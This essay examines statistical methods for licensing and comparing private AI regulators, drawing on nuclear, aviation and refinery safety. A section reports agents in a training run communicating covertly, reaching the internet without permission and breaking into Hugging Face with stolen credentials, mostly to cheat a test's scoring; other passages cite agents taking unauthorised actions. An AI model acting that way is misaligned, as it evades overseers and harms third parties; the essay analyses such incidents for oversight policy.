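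The AI example is even more sensitive to labels. B's score is 1.2 because its clients caused 19 more harms than expected. Every million uses that B moves from the low-risk to the high-risk class adds 45 expected harms, so relabelling about 420,000 uses, or 4% of the total, would bring its score down to 1.0. Relabelling a million would bring it to 0.81, better than A's, without preventing any harms. An authority should therefore assign the classes itself, or at least check a random sample of uses, and look closely at any regulator whose share of high-risk uses rises suddenly.

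### Regulators with only one or two clients

All these methods assume that a regulator has enough clients for their individual differences to average out, but a regulator of frontier AI may have too few. Suppose developer X, under regulator A, scores 0.72, while developer Y, under regulator B, scores 1.20. Data from billions of uses would make both scores more precise but would not show whether A is the better regulator or X the more careful company, because every use by X's customers reflects both X and A.

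If developers' scores vary by about 30% for reasons unrelated to their regulators, a regulator's score will typically be off by about 30% if it has one client and about 10% if it has ten. By a rough calculation, two regulators would each need about 17 clients for a true 20% difference between them to be statistically significant even half the time. There are too few frontier developers for that.

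One remedy is rotation, in which developers change regulators on a fixed schedule. In this example, X and Y swap regulators after two years.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 0.72 under A | 1.20 under B |
| Next two years | 0.80 under B | 1.08 under A |

Swapping the developers between regulators shows that each causes 10% less harm under regulator A than under regulator B. Most of the 40% gap in the first two years came from differences between the developers. The comparison holds even if AI becomes safer or more dangerous at the same rate for both developers.

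A regulator's influence can outlast its contract. If X kept the safeguards that A had required, its score might stay at 0.72 after the swap, and B would get credit for A's work. Frontier developers also release new models often, so the two periods would cover different products. A new regulator needs time to learn a developer's systems, though Clark and Hadfield's proposed handover of test sets and results would shorten that time. However, a regulator has less reason to be lenient with a client it knows it will lose anyway.

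The authority can also assign clients to regulators at random, which stops careful companies from gathering under one regulator and regulators from picking safe clients. This works best with many clients. With the same 30% variation, an authority that divided 200 chatbot companies among five regulators would detect a 20% difference between any two regulators about 85% of the time. With six frontier developers and three regulators, it would detect that difference only about 10% of the time, because two companies per regulator are too few to average out the differences between companies.

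Random assignment would also end the competition for clients that regulatory markets depend on, since a regulator could not win business by being cheaper. An authority could preserve some competition by assigning only new clients at random, or by letting each client choose between two regulators picked at random. With two to choose from, companies could still pick the more lenient one.

The authority could also have two regulators examine the same model separately, then compare the flaws each one found. The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act would allow this if a different IVO carried them out. Because the model would be the same, differences in the findings could not come from differences between clients. But this would compare how well the regulators find flaws, not how much harm they prevent, because any later harm would happen while both regulators oversaw the model.

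To compare harm, a developer could apply one regulator's safeguards to a random half of its users and the other regulator's to the rest. If the two sets of safeguards led to 45 and 60 harms per million high-risk uses, as in the first example, four million such uses in each half would usually be enough to show the difference. This would work for safeguards that operate on individual conversations, such as filters and warnings, but not for protecting a model's weights from theft or deciding whether to release the model, because those measures affect every user at once.

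## Why the absence of catastrophes does not identify a good regulator

Each method so far for comparing private regulators needs dozens or hundreds of recorded harms. But the harms governments worry about most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, may not happen even once during a regulator's licence. If none does, the licensing authority has only a clean record to judge the regulator by, and a careless regulator could easily have the same record.

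### How much a clean record shows

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per unit of exposure, then over n units

chance of no events = e^(−λn)

For AI, the unit could be a system-year, meaning one system in use for one year. After n system-years without an accident, an authority can rule out any accident rate λ at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, the conventional threshold. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

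A hundred system-years without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below 3 in 100 a year. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 accident-free system-years, or 300 years of experience with 100 systems. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years, because the upper bound on the rate after one accident in n system-years is 4.74/n.

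*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, and Paddock said that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016).

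Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate and similar ones from Volvo and MobilEye used the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The rule of three avoids this flaw because it comes directly from the Poisson formula, but it applies only to a record with no events.

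Waymo's mileage is now about 200 times the 2016 record and close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. A robotaxi company can build up exposure quickly by adding cars. A frontier AI developer does not gain independent system-years in the same way by adding users, because every user depends on the same model and safeguards.

### A good regulator and a lax one

In this invented example, a good regulator's clients together have a 0.01 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 0.05 chance. The authority doesn't know which kind it has licensed and initially considers both equally likely. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record without catastrophes supports "good" over "lax". It is the chance of that record under a good regulator divided by its chance under a lax one.

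| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if good | Chance if lax | Likelihood ratio for "good" | Probability that the regulator is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 25 | 78% | 29% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 75 | 47% | 2% | 20 | 95% |

Ten clean years barely change the authority's view, although the lax regulator is five times as dangerous. A ratio of 20, which would make the authority about 95% sure, takes 75 years. For any two rates, the time needed is

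years = ln(20) ÷ (lax rate − good rate)

The formula uses the difference between the rates, so the wait gets longer as both regulators get safer. If the rates were 0.001 and 0.01, the lax regulator would be ten times as dangerous as the good one, but it would take 333 years without a catastrophe to reach the same ratio.

A catastrophe is stronger evidence, but far from conclusive. The chance of exactly one catastrophe in ten years is 9% under the good regulator and 30% under the lax one, a ratio of about 3.4. If good and lax regulators were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this one is lax is now 77%, so an authority that revoked its licence would have nearly a one in four chance of closing a good regulator. If the authority had reason to think beforehand that four in five regulators were good, that probability would be only 46%. Two catastrophes in ten years would give a ratio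 of about 17, but no government would want to wait for a second catastrophe before acting.

The simplest outcome rule is to revoke a regulator's licence after any catastrophe. Under this rule, 61% of lax regulators would keep their licences over ten years, and about 10% of good ones would lose theirs.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s about software whose failure could kill people. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

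In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. For a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, the average wait for one failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, a single failure would leave a large margin of error in the estimated failure rate.

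One possible shortcut is to fix each fault that testing reveals and predict the repaired program's reliability from the pattern of earlier failures. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this kind to published data on six programs. Even if the model stayed accurate at extreme levels of reliability, finding just the last fault that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

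The other shortcut is redundancy. Separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. AI developers face the same problem when they use a filter, trained refusals and account monitoring to stop dangerous requests, since a well-disguised request may get past all three.

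Testing for shared failures runs into the original problem again. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who concluded that the versions failed independently would think the system about 300 times safer than it was.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone with no prior opinion who sees a period without failure should assign a 50% chance to another failure-free period of the same length. On that basis, ten years without an AI catastrophe would justify only even odds of avoiding one for the next ten.

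In their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence about it, and how confident somebody needs to be. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could recognise a wrong answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For avionics, however, Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bound from testing before use is still not low enough.

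### Why AI records are weaker still

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, so it overstates how much a licensing authority can learn from a clean record. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. If a clean record counted only for the current model, six months of it would favour the good regulator in the example by a ratio of 1.02. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make software worse by an unlimited amount, so engineers gain confidence in a fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards. They also warned that a record from one environment does not carry over to another. A model's safe year as a chatbot is weak evidence that it will be safe as an agent with access to a company's servers.

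A regulator lasts longer than any one model, so its record over many models is still some evidence of its skill. But the risk from its clients' models can change even if its skill does not. If models became more dangerous each year, ten years without a catastrophe would mostly reflect the regulator's performance on less dangerous models than the ones it oversees now.

Causes that affect several developers also make it harder to tell a good regulator from a lax one. For example, a new technique for getting past safeguards could work on several developers' models, whoever regulates them. Suppose such causes add 0.02 a year to the chance of a catastrophe under either regulator, which makes the rates 0.03 and 0.07. A clean record is as informative as before, because the difference between the rates is the same. But one catastrophe in ten years is now only 1.6 times as likely under the lax regulator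 as under the good one, instead of 3.4 times, and the probability that the regulator is lax falls from 77% to 61%. An investigation might establish whether the regulator could have dealt with the cause, but that would be a judgement about its work rather than its results.

Revoking a licence after a catastrophe would come too late for the victims, but the threat of it gives a regulator some reason to be careful. In the example, however, being lax raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by only four percentage points. If the licence is worth $100 million to its owner, the expected cost of being lax is about $4 million a year, so a regulator that could save more than that by cutting tests would profit from doing so.

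### Pooling records across countries

One reply is that authorities can pool their experience. If 15 countries each licensed a regulator that used the same methods, they would accumulate 75 regulator-years in five years, enough to reach the ratio of 20 in the example if no catastrophe occurred.

Pooling records could help governments compare methods, but it is much less useful for comparing regulators. A pooled record describes the group's average, so one lax regulator could go unnoticed among 14 good ones. The regulators in the group also have to be alike. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a forecast based on similar products can be wrong because the sample is small or because the new product is not similar enough to the old ones, and that engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

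Pooling evidence across countries is less informative for frontier AI because the same few models serve customers in most countries. Fifteen regulators overseeing one developer's model for a year would gain something closer to one year of experience than to 15. Pooling also does not reduce the human harm involved in gathering the evidence. If all 15 regulators were lax and their risks were independent, the countries would expect nearly four catastrophes among them over five years.

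### Starting from prior evidence

An authority has evidence about a regulator beyond its accident record, including its methods, staff and test results. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the record, but a full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible accident rate, which no expert can honestly supply. Reliability engineers have therefore developed conservative Bayesian methods, which require only one or two statements of belief and fill in the rest with the least favourable assumptions consistent with those statements.

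Suppose experts are 90% confident, before any record exists, that catastrophes under a regulator will happen at a rate of 0.01 a year or less. The authority wants to be confident that the rate is no more than 0.05. The least favourable assumption is that a regulator in the 90% has a rate of exactly 0.01, and one in the remaining 10% has a rate just above 0.05. After T clean years, the confidence is at least

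0.9e^(−0.01T) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.01T) + 0.1e^(−0.05T))

This comes to 93% after ten years and 95% after 19. The rule of three would require 60 years without a catastrophe for the same claim, about 40 more than this method.

However, the experts had nearly all of this confidence at the start. Ten years of experience raised it from 90% to 93%, and if they had begun at 50%, it would have reached only 60%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for software. An observer who can test a program for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe from the beginning that its typical time to failure is a million hours in order to conclude that it is.

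The value of the method therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all of n earlier projects. With no other information, the chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so ten successes in ten attempts would justify about 92%. But success in their example means that the product was in fact reliable enough, which nobody can observe for catastrophic AI risk. Experts would have to rely on evidence about process, such as the quality of the regulator's tests. If that evidence were equally good for two regulators, the authority would start with the same belief about both, and clean records for both would give it no reason to rate one above the other.

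### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Small accidents are common enough to count, and in some fields their sizes follow a regular pattern that analysts can extend to large ones. Insurers do this for natural disasters. The usual tool is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. In the simplest version, a power law, the share of incidents with losses above x is

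(x ÷ x₀)^(−α)

where x₀ is the smallest loss that counts and α describes how quickly large losses become rarer.

Suppose a regulator's clients have 100 incidents a year that each cost more than $1 million, and the sizes of the losses suggest that α is 1.2. The predicted rate of incidents above $1 billion, the property threshold in the FRONTIER Act, is 100 × 1,000^(−1.2), or 0.025 a year. An authority could make that prediction without having seen a billion-dollar incident.

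The estimate is rough because a small error in α greatly changes the predicted rate this far into the tail. With one year's 100 incidents, the predicted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.13. Five years' data narrows the range to between 0.012 and 0.052, which still covers almost the whole gap between the good regulator and the lax one. Even so, this method is much faster than waiting for catastrophes, and statistically it is the most promising of the three replies.

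The weakness of extrapolating from small harms is the assumption that large harms come from the same process. That is plausible for break-ins by AI agents, since an attack on a hospital network may differ from one on a small business mainly in scale, but it is much less plausible for biological weapons. If two regulators had identical records on fraud and bad medical advice, extrapolation would give them the same score even if only one tested whether models help people make toxins. Near misses on the way to a biological attack would be more relevant than unrelated small harms, but harder to count.

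We cannot tell from data on small harms whether the same pattern holds for large ones. Butler and Finelli made this argument about models of software failure. Experiments at ordinary levels of reliability can show that a model is wrong, but not that it is right at extreme levels.

### The revocation rule in the FRONTIER Act

Fathom said that the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" and let the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". For catastrophes, evidence from the field will usually take decades to appear and will then be hard to interpret.

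The bill's wording is more careful than that description. The ground for revocation is inadequate mitigation rather than an accident, so the Under Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, and an IVO could not defend itself simply by pointing to a clean record.

Accident records could hardly show whether a model met the standard. In the earlier illustration, a model passed with a 1% chance of catastrophe and failed with a 3% chance. If these are annual figures, it would take about 150 years without a catastrophe for that record to be 20 times as likely at 1% as at 3%, and the developer will have withdrawn the model long before then. The bill also requires IVOs and developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for only five years. In the example of the good and lax regulators, five years without a catastrophe are 1.2 times as likely under the good regulator as under the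 lax one.

The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge the safeguards directly, using IVOs' reports and any extra assessments the office ordered, for example after a critical safety incident or a significant change to a model. These could show that an IVO had overlooked an obvious weakness, but not how often the models it approved would cause a catastrophe. A decision to revoke its license would therefore rest on a judgment of the quality of its work. After a disaster, officials would also be under pressure to make that judgment quickly, and the example suggests that they could easily be wrong.

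The bill may change before anyone has to apply the rule. Rep. Lori Trahan was reworking it in November 2026 and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes concern state laws, incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new models, not the grounds for revoking a licence. Broader incident reporting would still help the Under Secretary, because thefts of model weights and losses of control are likely to be more common than catastrophes.

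## Near misses and other leading indicators as targets

Catastrophes are too rare to count, but a licensing authority could count precursor events, the less serious events that are steps on the way to one. A near miss is the most familiar kind. Precursor counts are one type of leading indicator, a measure that should change before harm does. Their link to catastrophe is

catastrophe rate = Σ (rate of each precursor type × chance that one such event leads to a catastrophe)

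Suppose a regulator's clients have 20 incidents a year in which an AI agent escapes its test environment, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. They also have one theft of a model's weights every two years, with a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. The expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.025 a year. Thefts account for a fifth of the risk, although escapes are 40 times as common. The formula leaves out any catastrophe caused by a type of incident nobody listed.

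### Statistical power and severity

In another invented example, two regulators oversee the same amount of activity, but regulator A's clients have 20 escapes in a year and regulator B's have 40. If both had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap that large only about one year in 100, so the authority has good reason to investigate B after a single year. If each escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the catastrophe rates are 0.02 and 0.04 a year. An authority that looked only at catastrophes would need about 150 years without one before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

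The comparison fails if A's escapes are more serious than B's. Suppose each of B's 40 escapes has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, while each of A's 20 still has a 1 in 1,000 chance. B's clients then cause an expected 0.004 catastrophes a year and A's cause 0.02. An authority that capped escapes at 30 a year would punish B, even though its clients pose a fifth of the risk that A's do.

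### How the US nuclear regulator scores precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated the severity of individual accident precursors since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program calculates how close real events in nuclear power plants came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt.

Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff screen each report against a list of criteria. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), staff received 165 reports in 2024 and screened out 141. They analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a plant that had issued no report.

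For an event that could start an accident, such as losing the outside electricity supply, the staff then use a computer model of the plant to calculate the chance that, given that event, the remaining defences would also fail. In a much simplified example, the fuel melts only if all the emergency generators fail (1 in 100), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 20) and the operators do not restore power in time (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance of losing them all might be 3 in 100, and the result would rise to 3 in 20,000.

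For a fault that did not start an accident, the staff calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the generator in the same plant was broken for 94 days, and the plant loses outside power about 0.03 times a year. The increase is

0.03 × (94 ÷ 365) × (3/20,000 − 1/20,000) ≈ 0.8 in a million

A fault that lasted nine months would score about 2 in a million.

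The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the thresholds for the risk of core damage. A fault counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, and any event is an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. For events that could start an accident, the lowest threshold varies by plant and is sometimes higher than 1 in a million, so a riskier event at one plant may not count while a less risky one at another does. In 2024 the staff estimated a 6 in a million chance of core damage after a transformer fire at the Waterford plant, but the fire did not count because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas counted at 4 in a million.

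The NRC counts an event whether or not anyone was to blame. Inspectors first suspected that poor work had caused a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, but later decided that they could not attribute the failure to it. The staff still analysed the failure and recorded a precursor for each of the plant's two reactors. A private regulator's count would need a rule on this point, since an authority that excluded blameless events would have to decide whether anyone was at fault before it could count an event.

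Hunter reports 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, with no significant trend. He concludes that current oversight remains effective, but with only about seven precursors a year, a moderate change in risk could go unnoticed.

Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If the two were equally serious, a total weighted by severity is about as uncertain as a plain count of five events. Weighting therefore accounts for differences in severity but loses most of the statistical power that made precursors attractive.

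Precursors this serious are also too rare to use for comparing individual operators. The United States has about 94 working reactors, so a two-reactor plant would average about one precursor every six years. The South Texas plant had three in 2024, after only one in the program's earlier history. Those three are a good reason to inspect the plant, but they are a weak basis for ranking it against others.

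The NRC's own performance goals, which it reports to Congress, include preventing precursors of high safety significance at commercial plants. This is more like a target for a private regulator than one for its clients, although the NRC can draw on a whole industry's record.

### Texas City and Heinrich's triangle

An indicator can also improve while the risk of disaster grows. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, even though three workers died in accidents there that year.

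In 2007, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal-injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and awkward lifting, which can become rarer while pipes corrode and alarms stop working. The Chemical Safety Board found more relevant warnings. The unit had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups.

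Many safety managers had learned to trust minor injuries as a guide to serious ones because of Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In a 1931 book he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 of the same kind caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People often concluded that cutting minor accidents would cut deaths in proportion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele later objected that nobody could examine Heinrich's original records, and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

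The triangle also has defenders. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, researchers at a US government institute for workplace safety, studied more than 25,000 mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Both sides may be right, since badly run sites may have more accidents of every kind, but a site can reduce its minor injuries without addressing the hazards that kill people.

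Suppose a refinery has 290 falls a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a death, and 10 gas leaks, each with a 1 in 500 chance. Halving the falls would cut the number of accidents by 48% but expected deaths by only about 6%. Halving the leaks would cut accidents by less than 2% but expected deaths by almost 44%. For AI, bad medical answers and agents escaping their test environments may differ as much in their risk of severe harm as falls and leaks do.

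After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended indicators specifically for leaks, fires and explosions. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard in 2010 that sorts them into four tiers. The last column of this table shows how an authority might adapt the tiers to AI agents.

| Tier | Refineries and chemical plants | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences, such as a death or a large release | An agent damages another organisation's systems |
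| 2 | A smaller leak | An agent enters another organisation's systems without damaging them |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as pressure above the safe limit | An agent gets past one safeguard and another stops it |
| 4 | Weak management, such as overdue inspections | Overdue repairs to safeguards, or agent records that nobody has reviewed |

Companies report the first two tiers publicly, usually as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, and use the lower two mainly for their own management. That division makes sense because outsiders are likely to notice a large leak, whereas a company can easily lower its tier 3 count by recording fewer events.

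### Which AI events could serve as precursors

The most obvious candidates are theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, unauthorised actions by agents, and safeguard failures. An authority would have to estimate a separate chance of catastrophe for each, because they lead to different catastrophes. A thief with a model's weights could remove its safeguards and ask it for help with a weapon, while an agent that ignores its limits might cause damage without any human attacker.

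Existing laws cover near misses and other precursors unevenly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act bases its definition of a serious incident mainly on harm that has already happened. New York's RAISE Act now uses SB 53's definition, which leaves out weight thefts and losses of control that hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so it would collect more precursors. None of these definitions lists safeguard failure as its own category. Sidhu and colleagues also found that AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

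In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that add a category called control incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The definition excludes attacks by outsiders, which have different causes, but reporters still have some discretion over what counts as "significant".

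### Key risk and control indicators

Some leading indicators can be measured without anything going wrong in service. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers use two kinds. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If a model crosses a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching control threshold.

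The thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society will accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. An analyst who has a model of the risk can calculate the tolerance or either of the two thresholds from the other two numbers.

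In an invented example, 100 people a year seriously try to use a model to plan an attack, and each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if the model helped without restriction. That is an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the tolerance is 0.001 a year, the safeguards have to prevent 99% of them. If a newer model doubles each person's chance of success, the safeguards have to prevent 99.5%.

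An authority could require a private regulator to keep every client above its control threshold, and could check this before anyone was hurt. The weak point is the link between a test score and a real attack. Campos and colleagues suggest estimating that link through structured surveys of experts, asking, for instance, how well a model would have to do on particular tasks to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. If an estimate were wrong, every threshold based on it would be wrong too.

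Developers' indicators need to improve before regulators could use them as targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 6% for its control indicators. The company scored each risk out of 64 before and after its safeguards, but set no maximum for the remaining risk. It also promised "rigorous" security without defining the word.

Another approach looks for combinations of warning signs. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied such a method to the incidents of summer 2026. It was concerned that several AI systems had shown similar behaviour, including deception and acquiring resources without permission. This approach may help analysts notice a new danger, but it doesn't produce a number that an authority could write into a licence.

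### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard it would be to score an AI precursor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events leading up to it. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal software store, although the agents in that run were supposed to work separately. On 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both kinds of behaviour in late May.

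The store failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day. The leaders responsible did not know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. Staff repaired the store and resumed cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face and obtained some private data.

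Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It said the attack had not affected its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover the company's safeguards or its response.

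According to Mission Local, a California official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. It would also fit the American agencies' description of a control incident.

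An authority would then have to decide how many precursors to record. It could count the incident once, or count each of the 700 agents or each break-in. Under the NRC's approach, the failure to isolate the agents would be a fault that lasted most of the 54 days from 26 May to 19 July, and the attack would be a further event. The authority would also have to estimate the chance that such an attack ends in catastrophe, and it has no equivalent of the NRC's plant models. An attack with a 1 in 100 chance would add as much to the score as 100 events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, so that estimate would determine the score.

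The May events show that precursors can give useful warning. An authority that had learned of them at the time would have had about six weeks to act before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them. It is harder to know how often similar signs lead to nothing, because people search the records mainly after something has gone wrong.

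### What would validate an AI precursor

An authority would want evidence that a precursor predicts harm before putting it into a target. It could test this on harms that are common enough to count. For example, it could record how often agents in 200 different products exceed their permissions over six months, then see whether the products with the highest rates cause the most damage to other organisations over the next six months. It would have to check every product equally thoroughly for both violations and damage, or the results might only show which companies keep good records. A positive result would support using permission violations as a precursor for break-ins, but not for biological weapons.

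Researchers could replay an event to estimate the chance that it gets worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. Researchers could restart the agent several hundred times from a recorded point in a simulated network. If it never tried to cause serious damage in 500 attempts, the rule of three would put the chance of it trying below about 0.6% under those conditions, with 95% confidence.

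Such figures depend heavily on the set-up. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The testers also allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary products. In simulated tests, an agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

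Replays can show whether an agent would attempt something catastrophic, but not whether it would succeed. Judging that requires an accident model like the NRC's, with estimates that nobody can check against experience.

### Why a limit on precursors discourages finding them

A limit on precursors such as near misses, like a limit on reported harms, rewards a regulator for finding fewer of them. The temptation to overlook them is greater than with ordinary harms because a near miss may have no victim to complain. Nobody repairs the faults behind undetected precursors, so the rate of catastrophes could rise while the number of recorded precursors fell.

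Current incident counts already depend on who is willing to look for incidents and publish them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public sources, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its own models. A limit based on that list would penalise the company that disclosed the most.

In October 2026 Anthropic itself disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website after a practice form failed to load. The government processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If each application counted as a precursor, this harmless mistake would use up a 20-event limit. The White House has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but at the end of November companies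 were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

Aviation separates learning from punishment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. A licensing authority could similarly collect data on minor precursors without setting a limit on them, and set limits only on serious events that outsiders would probably discover anyway, such as break-ins at other companies.

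The authority could also set targets for how well a regulator finds and fixes problems. Examiners could plant a known number of violations in clients' test systems and require the regulator to find 90% of them. The authority could also limit the time between the first sign of a serious incident and its discovery. At OpenAI that took 68 days, if the first sign was the note of 12 May. A regulator that searched more thoroughly would do better on both measures, though an outside investigator would need to date the first sign for the second.

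## Probabilistic safety goals that cannot be checked by observation

A licensing authority could also set a probabilistic safety goal for the catastrophe itself. An accident-free record cannot prove within a useful time that a regulator's clients meet the goal, so the proof has to come from a model of how accidents happen. Nuclear and aviation authorities have used this approach for decades.

### How a social goal became a number

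Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk from an American power reactor. Officials judged whether a plant posed "undue risk" without stating how much risk they were accepting. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted them to try to state it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, Hossein Nourbakhsh's 2025 history, traces what followed.

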